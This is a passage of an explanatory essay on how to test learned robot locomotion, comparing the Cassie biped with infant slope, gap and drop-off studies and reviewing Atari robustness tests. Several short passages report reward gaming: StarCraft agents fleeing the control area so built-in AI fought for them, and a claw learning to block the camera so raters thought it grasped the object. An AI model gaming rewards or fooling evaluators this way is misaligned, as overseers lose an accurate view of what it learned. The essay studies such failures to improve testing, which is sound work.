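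The same selection effect can occur with walking robots. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* calculates its gait measures only for robots that finish the terrain. A robot that falls at every tall hurdle would then have good gait measures because they come only from easy courses. Comparing two policies only on courses that both completed would remove some of this bias, provided that their success rates are reported alongside the result.

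Ji and colleagues tested whether their judging model could identify which of two moments in a run was further along. It was correct 83% of the time overall and about 90% on simulated footage. That seems accurate enough to compare averages over many runs, but any single run's score could be wrong, and the team calls its interpretations "judge-dependent".

Success can also depend on when someone checks. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) present *SPECOLA*, a tool that measures how narrowly a simulated run meets or misses a requirement. They looked at 47 successful runs in which a robot put two mugs on two plates, and let the policy continue for one more second after each success. The mugs stayed correctly placed for the whole second in only 16 runs. In one of the others, the gripper was still holding a mug at the moment of success and then lifted it off the plate. A hurdle test that ends as soon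 as the robot's body passes the hurdle has a similar weakness, because it would miss a fall one step later.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to measure

All of these measures require someone to decide beforehand what might go wrong. Dharna and colleagues' collection of surprising AI behaviour includes a failure that nobody had anticipated. Jakob Foerster and other researchers were training agents to control small armies in the video game StarCraft II. Foerster recalls that the rewards were going up and that the team thought training was going as planned. When they looked at what the agents were doing, they found that the armies had learned to run out of the "field of control", the area in which the agents commanded them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite competently.

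The rewards were genuine, since the armies were doing better, but the agents had not learned to fight. The researchers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary. Counting the time steps spent outside the area would have revealed the trick immediately, but they had no reason to count them until they had watched the agents. With walking robots too, it makes sense to watch some runs before choosing what to measure.

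### Limits of videos and logs

Published videos usually show only selected runs. If a policy succeeds one time in five, a team that films ten runs has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Viewers may also disagree about what they saw. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate for a few seconds, then put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two considered this a failure and the third a success.

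A movement can also be mistaken for evidence of an intention. Dong and colleagues' speed data show that their robot stalled without body velocity information, but not why. They write that it "perceives the gap terrain as a dangerous area", but it might instead have been unable to control a run-up without information about its own velocity. Or standing still might have earned enough reward, as it probably did for Chen and colleagues' humanoid in front of the stepping stones.

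In a 2017 experiment, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, this kind of mistake became part of the training. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated claw and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. A program turned their choices into a reward. The people saw the scene from only one angle, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A log of the contact forces between the claw and the object would also have shown whether the claw was holding it.

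Testers can avoid much of this by fixing their rules beforehand. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write detailed success criteria before the test and that somebody else judge the runs. The judge should see the competing policies' runs in mixed order, without knowing which policy produced each. *Mulligan* (2026), which presents a method of collecting robot training data, follows similar rules. In its simulated tests, it also fixes in advance how many training steps a policy gets before evaluation, so nobody can pick the version that happened to perform best.

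The same approach works for choosing which runs to watch. Watching 20 runs drawn at random gives an 88% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in ten. For rarer problems, Mensah and Kress-Gazit suggest using the scores to pick out interesting runs, which on a hurdle course could be those with the smallest foot clearance or the largest tilt. A report should state which videos come from the random draw, because readers can't estimate how often a problem occurs from runs chosen for being the worst.

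Measures fixed in advance may turn out to be poorly chosen. Mensah and Kress-Gazit set a limit of 140 newtons on contact forces in a task where the robot had to turn on a stove. Among the successful runs, 42 of 49 for one policy and 47 of 50 for another exceeded the limit, always while a finger was pressing the button. Most of these rises were brief. They then wrote a rule that allowed short peaks of up to 280 newtons, which only 15 of the first policy's runs and 12 of the second's broke. The second rule seems more sensible, but they wrote it after seeing the forces, so a fair comparison of the two policies under it would need new runs. A fair comparison based on any behaviour first noticed in a video would also need new runs.

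A rule for selecting runs cannot make up for a missing comparison. If a robot slows down before a 40 cm hurdle, recording the same approach a thousand times gives a more precise estimate of the slowdown, but it does not show what the robot would have done at a 20 cm hurdle.

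## A walking robot tested like an infant

Psychologists who study babies learning to walk have the same problem. A baby who gets down a ramp safely may have judged the slope beforehand or may just have been lucky, and can't tell them which. Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, has worked on this since the 1990s. She and her colleagues use walkways with obstacles whose size they can change between trials while keeping the rest of the walkway the same. Crowley and colleagues, a team of roboticists and psychologists that includes Adolph, later rebuilt these obstacles in a simulator for the robot Cassie.

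### How the infant tests work

The sloping walkway has two flat platforms joined by a tilting section 91 cm long. In *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008), the experimenters could set the slope from 0 to 50 degrees in 2-degree steps. The infant starts on the upper platform, a parent waits beyond the lower one, and an experimenter walks alongside, ready to catch the infant. To test drop-offs, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph put the landing platform on a hydraulic lift that adjusted the drop from 0 to 90 cm in 1 cm steps (*Decisions at the Brink*, 2016). Other versions have gaps or narrow bridges.

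In *Learning to Move* (2008), Adolph gives several reasons for using these obstacles. They are new to the infants, so an infant who copes well can't be repeating something learned on the same obstacle. Of the 51 infants in the slope study, only nine had ever gone down a playground slide on their own. Experimenters can also vary the obstacles' size almost continuously and see whether the infant's behaviour varies with it. Finally, falling is unpleasant, so infants have a reason to avoid it.

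The older standard test, the visual cliff, has only a shallow side and a deep side, both under safety glass. Karasik and colleagues point out that infants quickly learn that the glass will hold them, so researchers can give each infant only one trial. Some infants also lean out over the glass and then retreat, and researchers record them as having avoided the drop, though they would have fallen without the glass.

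A 20-degree slope may be easy for one infant and impossible for another, so the experimenters begin by finding each infant's limit. They start at 4 degrees, add 6 degrees after every success, and subtract 4 after two failures in a row. They stop when they have found the steepest slope that the infant gets down at least two times out of three, while failing at least two times out of three on each of the next three steeper settings. In the 2008 study this took 33 trials on average. Slopes below the limit count as safe for that infant and slopes above it as risky, so the experimenters can compare what the infant can do with what it tries to do. An infant who judges slopes well will walk down the safe ones and will refuse the risky ones or slide down them.

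This procedure counts a refusal as a failure, which can make an infant's judgment look better than it is. An infant who could manage 26 degrees but refuses anything above 20 gets a limit of 20, so all its refusals look correct. Adolph and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate the ability of infants who never fall. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that experienced crawlers can tell safe slopes from risky ones to within 2 degrees, and some of that precision may come from the way the limit is set. But counting refusals as failures can't explain why some infants keep setting off down slopes on which they fall.

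### Infants who see the drop and step over it

Infants who have just begun to walk often try to walk down slopes that are too steep for them. For a 1997 monograph, Adolph followed infants from their first week of crawling until several weeks after they began to walk. At first they crawled headlong down steep slopes. Their judgement improved over the following weeks, mostly through everyday crawling on flat floors at home. When they started to walk, they had to learn about slopes all over again. In back-to-back trials on a risky 36-degree slope, new walkers held back when the experimenter set them down on their hands and knees, but walked over the edge when the experimenter stood them up.

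Adolph (2000) found the same pattern with gaps. Infants of 9 months, who had long experience of sitting but were new to crawling, avoided gaps that were too wide for them when sitting but fell into equally risky gaps when crawling. Adolph argues that fear of heights can't explain why they avoided the gaps when sitting, since a fearful infant would hold back in both postures. Poor eyesight isn't a good explanation for the falls either, because the infants looked at the obstacles and could perceive depth well enough to see the size of the drop.

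Kretch and Adolph (2013) compared crawlers, new walkers and experienced walkers on the adjustable drop-off. According to Karasik and colleagues, 12-month-olds who had just begun to walk went over the edge of a 90 cm drop, which is more than their own height, on half of the trials. Crawlers of the same age and 18-month-olds who had been walking for months crossed the safe drops and refused to cross the risky ones.

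In 2005, however, Witherington and colleagues found that new walkers avoided the deep side of a visual cliff just as crawlers did, which suggests that what they had learned from crawling carried over. Adolph and colleagues thought that incentives might explain the difference. In the slope and gap studies, adults cheered the infants on and offered them toys and food, while on the visual cliff they gave minimal encouragement. So in the 2008 study they tested 26 experienced crawlers and 25 new walkers, all about 12 months old, and asked the mothers to urge their infants on in some trials and warn them off in others. The new walkers went over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75% of trials when encouraged, and on more than half when discouraged. Incentives clearly affected what the infants did, but explained only part of it.

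### Counting steps before the edge

An infant can also adapt by changing how it walks down the slope, and the timing of that change matters. On the slope, gravity changes a walker's speed whether or not it planned anything, and the walker can feel the tilt through its feet. Neither can explain a change of gait on the flat platform, so if the steps there vary with the slope ahead, the walker must already have some information about that slope.

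Gill, Adolph and Vereijken (2009), in *Change in action*, measured this by covering the walkway with paper and inking the shoes of 12 infants aged about 16 months. Each infant walked down a shallow slope, at 20% of its own limit, and a steep one, usually at 80%. In the last 61 cm before the edge, the infants took an average of 2.5 steps before the shallow slope (roughly one every 24 cm) and 6.9 before the steep one (roughly one every 9 cm).

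The footprints on the slope support the same conclusion. On steep slopes, infants took 6.5 steps in the upper half and 3.6 in the lower half. If they had braked only after picking up speed, they would have taken long steps at the top and shorter ones further down, but Gill and colleagues did not find this pattern. They also checked whether infants simply walked more carefully after a fall, and found little effect. Across the study, infants took 8.5 steps down the slope after a failed trial and 8.2 after a successful one.

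On about 15% of successful walks, the infants felt the slope with a foot before stepping onto it. These walks are borderline cases, because the infant has planned its descent but has already touched the obstacle.

In the study's training experiment, 13 infants practised on slopes in eight sessions over three weeks, and 12 others did not practise. Neither group's adjustments on the starting platform improved. Crowley and colleagues cite the study for the claim that repeated practice on slopes does not help infants develop prospective adjustments. This seems a bit strong, because the groups were small and most of the infants were already adjusting on the platform in the first session, so they had less room to improve. Practice also made some difference on the slope itself. Averaged over the first and last sessions, infants who practised with gradually rising and falling slopes added about 0.26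 steps for each extra degree, compared with 0.15 for those who practised in random order and 0.13 for those who did not practise.

### Cassie's controller and training

Cassie has ten driven joints. The controller that Crowley and colleagues used has two layers, both of them neural networks with some memory of earlier time steps. The lower layer is a blind policy that had trained only on flat ground. Its parameters were then frozen, and the upper layer learned to add corrections to its output:

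$$\text{joint targets} = f_{\text{blind}}(\text{body}) + f_{\text{vision}}(\text{body},\ \text{terrain})$$

If the upper layer adds nothing, Cassie walks the way it learned to on flat ground. The upper layer can also change the rhythm of the steps and the timing between the left and right feet. The two layers set new joint targets 50 times a second, and a simple fixed controller turns these into motor torques 2,000 times a second.

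The terrain input is a grid of 600 exact heights, covering an area 1 metre wide and 1.5 metres long in front of the robot. At 0.8 metres per second, Cassie reaches an edge a little under two seconds after it first appears in the grid. But if the grid begins at the robot's feet, the far side of a 1 metre gap appears only when the near side is half a metre away, about 0.6 seconds before Cassie reaches the gap.

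Both layers have the same reward, which favours following the commanded speed and direction, using little torque, and stepping in time with an internal clock. Crowley and colleagues mention no term for obstacles. They trained the upper layer in four ways, using PPO in the simulator.

| Regimen | Terrain in training | Training iterations | Iterations on each test obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flat ground, hills, ridges, blocks, stairs | 110,000 | 0 |
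| Multi-test | Slopes, drop-offs, gaps and bridges in equal shares | 110,000 | 27,500 |
| Combined | About half standard terrain, half test obstacles | 110,000 | about 13,750 |
| Single-test | One test obstacle (a separate controller for each) | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The standard regimen is the closest to an infant's experience because the controller does not encounter the test obstacles during training. It does train on similar terrain, since hills are a lot like slopes, and stairs and blocks are a lot like drop-offs. The standard regimen also varied the commanded speed and direction, while the regimens with only test obstacles always commanded the robot to walk straight ahead at 0.8 metres per second.

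### What Cassie did at each obstacle

Cassie began each trial 3 to 3.5 metres from the obstacle and up to 25 cm off centre. Crowley and colleagues divided each obstacle's range of sizes into 101 levels of difficulty and tested each controller 50 times at every level, for a total of 5,050 trials per obstacle. Infants manage a few dozen trials before they get tired or fussy, and they often learn during the test. With 50 trials, the success rate at any one level is uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way. But neighbouring levels differ by only 0.9 degrees of slope or 1.5 cm of drop, so a trend across many levels is much more certain.

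In the table, "mixed controllers" are the three trained on the standard, multi-test and combined regimens, and a "specialist" is a controller trained on only the obstacle in question.

| Obstacle | Success | Last footfall before the obstacle | Speed on or over the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, 0 to 90° | All did better than the blind controller, the specialist best | Closer to the edge on steeper slopes, for the specialist only | Rose at first, then fell as the robot braked |
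| Drop-off, 0 to 1.5 m | All did better than the blind controller, the specialist best | Closer to the edge for higher drops, for all four | Rose with height |
| Gap, 0 to 1 m | Mixed controllers no better than the blind one, the specialist best | Closer to the edge for wider gaps, for all four | Rose with width |
| Bridge, 1.02 m down to 2 cm wide | Mixed controllers below 78% even on the widest bridge, the specialist best but still poor | No clear adjustment reported | Rose as the bridge narrowed |

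The slope results show why it matters when a change begins. The blind controller sped up as the slope got steeper and failed beyond about 27 degrees. The mixed controllers sped up until about 20 degrees and braked on steeper slopes, which let them get down slopes that the blind controller could not. The specialist began to brake at about 10 degrees. The braking helped, but it took place on the slope, where Cassie could already feel the tilt, so it may have been a reactive adjustment. An engineer looking only at success rates and average speeds might conclude that the robot planned its descent.

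Cassie's speed before the obstacle hardly changed as difficulty increased. In Crowley and colleagues' example, its average speed over the last two steps fell by 8%, from about 0.83 metres per second at the lowest difficulty to about 0.76 at half difficulty. Step length also stayed constant or decreased only slightly. By contrast, the infants in Gill's study shortened their steps by more than half before a steep slope.

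Foot placement is better evidence that Cassie prepared for obstacles. The starting distance varied by up to half a metre, so a robot that walked at a fixed rhythm would reach the edge at a different point in its stride each time, and its last footfall would be about half a step from the edge on average. With the mixed controllers, the last footfall was about 15 cm from the edge when the drop-off had no height, and about 8 cm from it at difficulties from roughly 25% upwards. To do this, Cassie must have lengthened its steps in some trials and shortened them in others. These changes would largely cancel out in the average step length, which could be why it hardly changed.

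The 25% level corresponds to a drop of about 38 cm. The controllers approached a drop of that size differently from flat ground, but from there up to 1.5 metres, the footfall stayed at about the same distance from the edge. Further adjustment may not be useful, since a foot already at the edge can't get much closer.

### What these results support

Adaptation, as defined earlier, requires a change of approach and a better outcome because of it. On gaps, the mixed controllers met only the first condition. They put the last foot closer to the edge as the gap widened, but got across no more often than the blind controller. The specialist succeeded more often, although its last steps were longer and more like the blind controller's. Crowley and colleagues suggest that the mixed controllers had learned a refined way of failing instead of discovering how to step across. Either measure alone would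 have been misleading, because these controllers appeared to cope with gaps when judged by foot placement and to ignore them when judged by success.

This is also the closest the study comes to showing that different behaviour can produce the same result. Crowley and colleagues report no reward scores, so they have no example of a controller that scored highly but ignored obstacles. On gaps and bridges, the success rates alone were enough to show that something was wrong.

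The finding about approach speed is hard to interpret, because the reward penalised departures from the commanded speed. Crowley and colleagues say the fixed command may have kept Cassie from learning that it could slow down. The small change they measured, from 0.03 metres per second above the command to 0.04 below it, fits this explanation. A penalty that treats too fast and too slow alike would be almost the same at both speeds.

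Infants' behaviour also depends on the penalty for a mistake. In *What Infants Know and What They Do*, Franchak and Adolph (2012) encouraged 17-month-olds to walk through openings of different widths. When the only penalty was getting stuck, the infants squeezed into openings that were too small. When the penalty was falling, they chose accurately. Separate measures of what they perceived were the same under both penalties. If Franchak and Adolph had tested only the first condition, they might have concluded that the infants couldn't judge the openings. Cassie's steady speed is similarly weak evidence that its network didn't use the terrain heights, and its foot placement is evidence that it did. Crowley and colleagues recommend training the same controller with a looser speed command, which would be a more informative test.

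Cassie also differed from the infants in having no good way to refuse an obstacle. An infant at the top of a 50-degree slope can sit down, slide, or stay where it is, and the experimenters count this as good judgement. Cassie's hardest obstacles were a vertical drop of 1.5 metres and a bridge 2 cm wide, and its only instruction was to walk straight ahead. It would have lost the reward for following the command by stopping. Walking off the edge of an impossible obstacle therefore does not show that Cassie misjudged the obstacle or failed to detect it. The main comparison in the infant research, between what an infant can do and what it attempts, is missing for Cassie.

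A version of the test could include refusal by giving the robot a modest reward for stopping safely. If the reward were too high, Cassie might stop in front of everything, as Chen and colleagues' humanoid did in front of the stepping stones. A robot that adapts would stop only at obstacles beyond its ability, and the experimenters could check this by measuring its ability separately without that reward.

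The bridge results may also reflect the reward more than the robot's ability to use the terrain heights. Even the widest bridge was about a metre across, and Cassie could start 25 cm to one side of the centre. It then had to drift or turn back towards the middle, despite the command to walk straight ahead. Crowley and colleagues mention the reward for holding a heading as one possible reason for the poor results.

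### Specialists and generalists

The single-test controllers did best on every obstacle after 20,000 iterations of training. The multi-test controller did worse despite 27,500 iterations on each of the same obstacles, so too little practice on each obstacle probably doesn't explain the difference. Crowley and colleagues think that the variety interfered with learning the best strategy for each obstacle, or that a controller with several obstacles to learn needs longer training or a larger network. Their data are not sufficient to choose between these explanations. Training a larger network on the same mixture would help to distinguish them.

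How far this applies to other robots is uncertain. Crowley and colleagues do not mention repeating the training with different random seeds. Thousands of test trials measure one controller precisely, but they are weak evidence of how another would behave after training on the same terrain, as the varied gaits of DeepMind's Humanoid show. A second and third training run would help establish whether Cassie's specialists still beat the generalists.

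The team tested each controller only at the end of its training. The infant studies followed change over weeks, so Gill and colleagues could see that infants were adjusting on the platform before their control on the slope became consistent. The number of steps infants took down the slope was reliably related to its angle for 48% of them in the first session and 96% in the last. Testing saved copies of Cassie's network from different stages of training would allow the same analysis. On gaps, for example, it could show whether the specialist went through a stage of stepping close to the edge and falling in, as the mixed controllers did, before it learned to cross.

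All of the tests took place in simulation, with exact terrain heights and none of the varied physics that engineers use to prepare a policy for a real robot. Crowley and colleagues chose this setup because they wanted to study learning, not produce a working robot. Cassie also jumped down high drop-offs and recovered from near-falls that would have damaged a physical robot, so testing these skills on hardware would have meant expensive repairs.

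### "Learning to learn"

Crowley and colleagues end by saying that infants generalise better than Cassie because infants are "learning to learn", a phrase the psychologist Harry Harlow introduced in 1949. Adolph uses it for the ability to gather information about an unfamiliar obstacle and work out a response on the spot, as opposed to remembering that slopes are dangerous or that sliding works. She expects an infant with this ability to cope with new obstacles the first time it meets them, and to find several different solutions. She also expects the ability to fail when the infant changes to a new posture, because balance works differently there.

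The infant data fit this fairly well. In one experiment, researchers put lead-filled shoulder packs on infants who were experienced walkers, which lowered the steepest slope they could manage by 4 to 5 degrees. The infants then treated as risky some slopes they had treated as safe with feather-light packs. An infant who had only memorised which slopes were safe would have made mistakes.

But the Cassie study doesn't test whether this is what the robot lacks, and any of several less interesting explanations might account for a good part of the difference. Infants can stop, and they can slow down without losing reward. They also practise a great deal, taking more than 2,000 steps an hour at 14 months by Adolph's estimate, along curved and interrupted paths through cluttered rooms. The comparison also makes infants look slightly better at generalising than they are. New walkers carry over almost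 nothing from months of crawling, a worse failure to generalise than Cassie's on slopes, where even the controller trained on standard terrain did better than the blind one.

The shoulder-pack experiment would be easy to repeat with Cassie. The experimenters would add a weight to its torso, measure how much this reduced the widest gap or steepest slope it could cross, and see whether it changed its approach to suit its reduced ability. Because Cassie's networks have some memory, they could in principle detect the extra load during the first few steps, before the robot reached the obstacle. If, even with the speed command relaxed, Cassie adjusted only to the terrain and never to its reduced ability, the case for Adolph's explanation would be stronger.

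### Borrowing control experiments as well

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that AI researchers should adopt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. In a keynote lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and then in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025), she argued mainly for control experiments, in which researchers think of other strategies that could have produced the same behaviour and design tests to detect them.

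Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse had been watching for small changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping. More correct answers under the original conditions would not have revealed this.

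Mitchell's examples from AI are language models. She and her colleagues gave visual puzzles to three reasoning models and asked for the rule behind each answer. When a model answered correctly, it stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Correct answers alone can therefore overstate an ability. Mitchell also warns against the opposite mistake, which is to miss an ability because an unrelated feature of the test keeps the system from showing it. Cassie's speed command could be such a feature.

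Tests on infants can also be unreliable, as another of Mitchell's examples shows. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down, and then nearly always reached for the helper. The researchers took this as a preference for kind behaviour. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bouncing to the other scenes, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original team disputed this in 2015, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Nearly all the slope, gap and drop-off studies described above come from Adolph and her collaborators, so they too would benefit from replication by other groups.

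Something other than the terrain ahead might be bringing Cassie's foot close to the edge. One control to rule this out would be a simulated visual cliff. The experimenters would add a drop-off to the grid of terrain heights but leave the physical ground flat, so Cassie couldn't detect the drop through its feet. If its last footfall still moved from 15 cm to 8 cm from the supposed edge, the grid must have caused the change. Infants discover the glass after one trial, but Cassie's parameters don't change during testing, so the experimenters could reset its memory and repeat the trial thousands of times.

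## Tests on easier, harder and unfamiliar obstacles

A simulated cliff would change what Cassie senses without changing the ground. Engineers more often change the obstacle itself and measure how often the robot still gets across. The right interpretation of the result depends on how they changed the obstacle.

### What each kind of change can show

Suppose a robot has trained on hurdles of 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm.

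A 25 cm hurdle lies between the training sizes, so it tests interpolation. The robot's legs can clear it, and the terrain heights are similar to those in training. If the robot fails, its policy has probably learned a separate response to each training height. A success is weaker evidence, because a step that clears 30 cm also clears 25 cm. The same problem affects *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which one policy takes a robot bicycle over tables 75 cm and 1 m high. A jump that clears the taller table would probably clear the lower one too. The paper reports that the robot changes its pitch as it approaches and crosses the tables. Comparing the pitch at the two heights would be a better test of whether the robot adapts its jump to the table's height.

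A 50 cm hurdle tests extrapolation, but a failure is hard to interpret. The legs may be too short or the motors too weak. The policy may use one fixed step that clears nothing higher than 45 cm. Or it may adjust well up to 40 cm and then produce poor commands because the sensor readings are unlike any in its training. To rule out a physical limit, engineers can train a specialist policy on 50 cm hurdles alone. If the specialist clears them with the same body, the original policy caused the failure. If the specialist also fails, the cause remains uncertain because its training may have gone badly.

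How far an obstacle falls outside the training range also matters. *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026) reports its 15 trials at heights outside the training range separately from its 30 ordinary single-obstacle trials, which is good practice. But those heights were only 1 to 3 cm outside the range, so a step with a little spare clearance could be enough to handle the difference.

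A gap, or two hurdles close together, would be a new kind of obstacle for this robot. It has had no reason to learn to cross either, so a failure is weak evidence about how it handles hurdles. A success is stronger evidence that it adapts, unless the motion it learned for hurdles also works on the new obstacle. For example, a robot that lifts its feet high for hurdles will also get over a log.

Finally, engineers can try a 5 cm hurdle, which is also outside the training range. If a robot clears 40 cm but trips over 5 cm, the limits of its legs don't explain the failure. Failures on easier obstacles are therefore especially useful, provided the obstacles really are easier. A smaller number in the simulator's settings doesn't guarantee this, so it helps to have an independent standard, such as whether people or a simple controller can handle the easy version.

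### A biped that did worse on smaller gaps

*Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (Tidd, 2023) describes 2020 experiments with a simulated two-legged robot. The robot had 12 driven joints and a depth camera pointed at the ground around its feet and at least two steps ahead. Tidd trained a separate policy for each of five terrains.

Training began on the easiest of ten levels. When the robot reached the end of the terrain three times in a row, the terrain became harder by a fixed amount. Gaps, for example, grew from 10 cm to 100 cm in steps of 10 cm. During this stage, artificial forces held up the robot's body and guided its joints through a simple walking motion. Once the terrain reached its final difficulty, the program gradually removed these forces and then added random pushes that grew to as much as 1,000 newtons.

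Tidd then tested the policies at four difficulties, without guiding forces or pushes. Each course had seven obstacles of the same kind in a row, except that stairs and stepping stones came in groups. The figures are the average percentage of the course that the robot covered in 500 trials.

| Terrain | Easiest level | 20% below final level | Final training level | 20% above final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
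| Curved flat path | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Gaps | 45.3 | 15.4 | 72.3 | 11.5 |
| Hurdles | 24.5 | 62.3 | 58.5 | 32.5 |
| Stairs | 88.1 | 80.2 | 57.6 | 50.5 |
| Stepping stones | 12.5 | 87.4 | 60.5 | 26.7 |

The gap policy covered 72.3% of the course when the gaps were 100 cm wide, but only 15.4% when they were 80 cm wide. Physical limits might explain the poor result at 120 cm, but not the one at 80 cm, because a robot that can cross 100 cm gaps is physically able to cross narrower ones.

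Distance covered is an awkward unit, because a robot that falls at an early gap gets no chance at the later ones. A rough calculation turns it into a success rate for each gap. If the seven gaps divide the course into eight equal stretches, and the robot clears each gap with probability p, then it covers on average

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} p^k$$

of the course. On this assumption, the robot cleared about 90% of the 100 cm gaps it reached, 19% of the 80 cm gaps and 75% of the 10 cm gaps. At 120 cm it covered less than an eighth of the course, so it usually fell at the first gap or before it.

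The controller might do better at 10 cm than at 80 cm because a robot with a long stride steps over most 10 cm gaps by luck and falls only when a foot lands in one. An 80 cm gap needs a take-off close to the edge. This is a guess, but a log of the footfalls would show whether the take-off point depended on the gap.

Tidd concludes that the gap policy had overfitted to the final difficulty. The robot had trained on smaller gaps and passed each level before moving on, but always with the guiding forces at full strength. By the time the forces were gone, every gap was a metre wide, so the robot never had to cross a small gap unaided. The policy may have forgotten how to cross smaller gaps, or it may never have learned to do so without the forces.

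Tidd's training curves, which plot the average reward per episode, could not have revealed the problem because they included only 100 cm gaps once the terrain reached its final difficulty.

The other rows also need care. On stairs, the robot did worse as the steps got higher. Most people would expect this from a robot that adapts, but one that always lifted its feet high enough for the 17 cm steps at the final level could produce much the same results. On stepping stones, a step can miss by being too long or too short. The policy did best when the stones were slightly closer together than at the final level, and did badly when they were closer together or farther apart than that, especially at the easiest level. A fixed pattern of steps would give this kind of result, but so could a policy that adjusts its steps over a narrow range.

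Tidd suggests training on several difficulties at once, which seems sensible but may reduce performance. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that four-legged robots trained to jump sideways and backwards as well as forwards lost some of their peak jumping performance. On the Cassie robot, specialist controllers also beat those with more varied training.

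### Video games with the danger removed

People who study game-playing agents have used easier tests more systematically. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) present HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 modified versions of Atari games. They argue that failure on a harder test doesn't show whether an agent has a flawed strategy or has merely reached its limit, so most of their versions make the game simpler or change only its appearance.

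In the game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In one HackAtari version, all the cars are stopped, so crossing should be trivial. The C51 agent scored 32 in the original game and 0 with the cars stopped. An agent trained with PPO, the algorithm behind many of the walking robots described earlier, fell from 31 to about 8. But IMPALA, an agent with a more elaborate network, went from 33 to 35, so it was still possible to cross the road.

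Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, with one to four modified versions of each. To compare games with very different scoring, they used an expert-normalised score

$$\frac{A - R}{|H - R|}$$

where A is the agent's score, R the score of an agent that presses buttons at random, and H the score of a professional human game tester. A value of 1 means that the agent plays as well as the professional. Every algorithm's normalised score dropped significantly when they took the modified games together.

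A closer comparison with people used one modified version of each of 15 games and 128 participants recruited online. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the modified version for 15. On the modified versions, people's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, which handled the changes best among the agents that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half its score in 10 of them.

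These numbers probably exaggerate the difference. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 versions partly because most agents did worse on them and partly because they expected that people would not. People also played the modified version last, after up to half an hour of practice. They could keep learning as they played, while the agents' networks were fixed. Having another group play the original game twice would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. Agents also did not always do worse. In the game StarGunner, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stood still.

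Some of the failures do have a convincing explanation. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is by tracking that paddle. One HackAtari version freezes the opponent after it returns the ball, which ought to make the game easier, but the PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15. The agent had apparently learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. A walking robot could similarly learn to rely on ramps if the tall hurdles in training always came after one.

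A low score on a simplified game can also mean that the simplification removed ways to earn points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo earns points for reaching her baby, collecting fruit and punching the monkeys that attack her. When the monkeys and their coconuts were removed, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in this game put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the baby. If so, the agent had little left to do in the safe version. That is a serious fault, but it is closer to the goal misgeneralisation that Langosco and colleagues describe than to a failure to adjust to the size of a danger.

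### When an unfamiliar picture is enough to cause failure

A simplified game also looks different, and this alone might impair a network trained only on the original. The HackAtari results strongly support this objection. In a boxing game, the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its own boxer turned red, even though the fight itself was unchanged.

Agents that work with objects instead of raw pictures help separate the two explanations. One of them receives only the outlines of the objects on the screen, without their colours. It scored 96 in the boxing game whether or not its boxer was red. On Freeway it scored 33 with both the usual cars and black cars, but 0 when the cars stopped, a drop that colour can't explain.

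SCoBots, which convert the screen into a description of its objects and then choose actions with a decision tree, had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. They lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games in the comparison with people. But object-based agents in general did badly on most of the versions that changed the gameplay and not just the colours. Their inputs may still have been unfamiliar, because a road on which nothing moves is a new situation whether an agent receives it as pixels or as a description of objects.

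Engineers can check for this in robots by changing the sensor readings in a way that doesn't affect the task, such as adding a harmless texture to the ground in the depth images. If the robot then trips on flat ground, its failure on a 5 cm hurdle is weak evidence of how it judges hurdles. This objection applies less to a hurdle between two training sizes, because the policy was trained on readings on either side of it.

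### A high average with a weak spot

Tests over many obstacle sizes and terrains produce many results, and papers usually report the average first. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that makes a humanoid robot copy recorded human movements while adjusting its feet to the terrain. The policy receives the recorded movement, readings from the robot's own body, and a grid of 187 terrain heights around the robot. In simulation, it completed 94.0% of 1,650 trials on uneven terrain.

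Those trials covered five kinds of movement on 11 terrains (four slopes, four heights of box and three heights of stairs), with 30 trials of each movement on each terrain. The table gives the percentage of trials completed. The averages over all 11 terrains come from adding up the individual results.

| Movement | Flat ground | Average over 11 terrains | 20 cm box | Stairs with 15 cm risers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
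| Walking | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Dancing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Backflip | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
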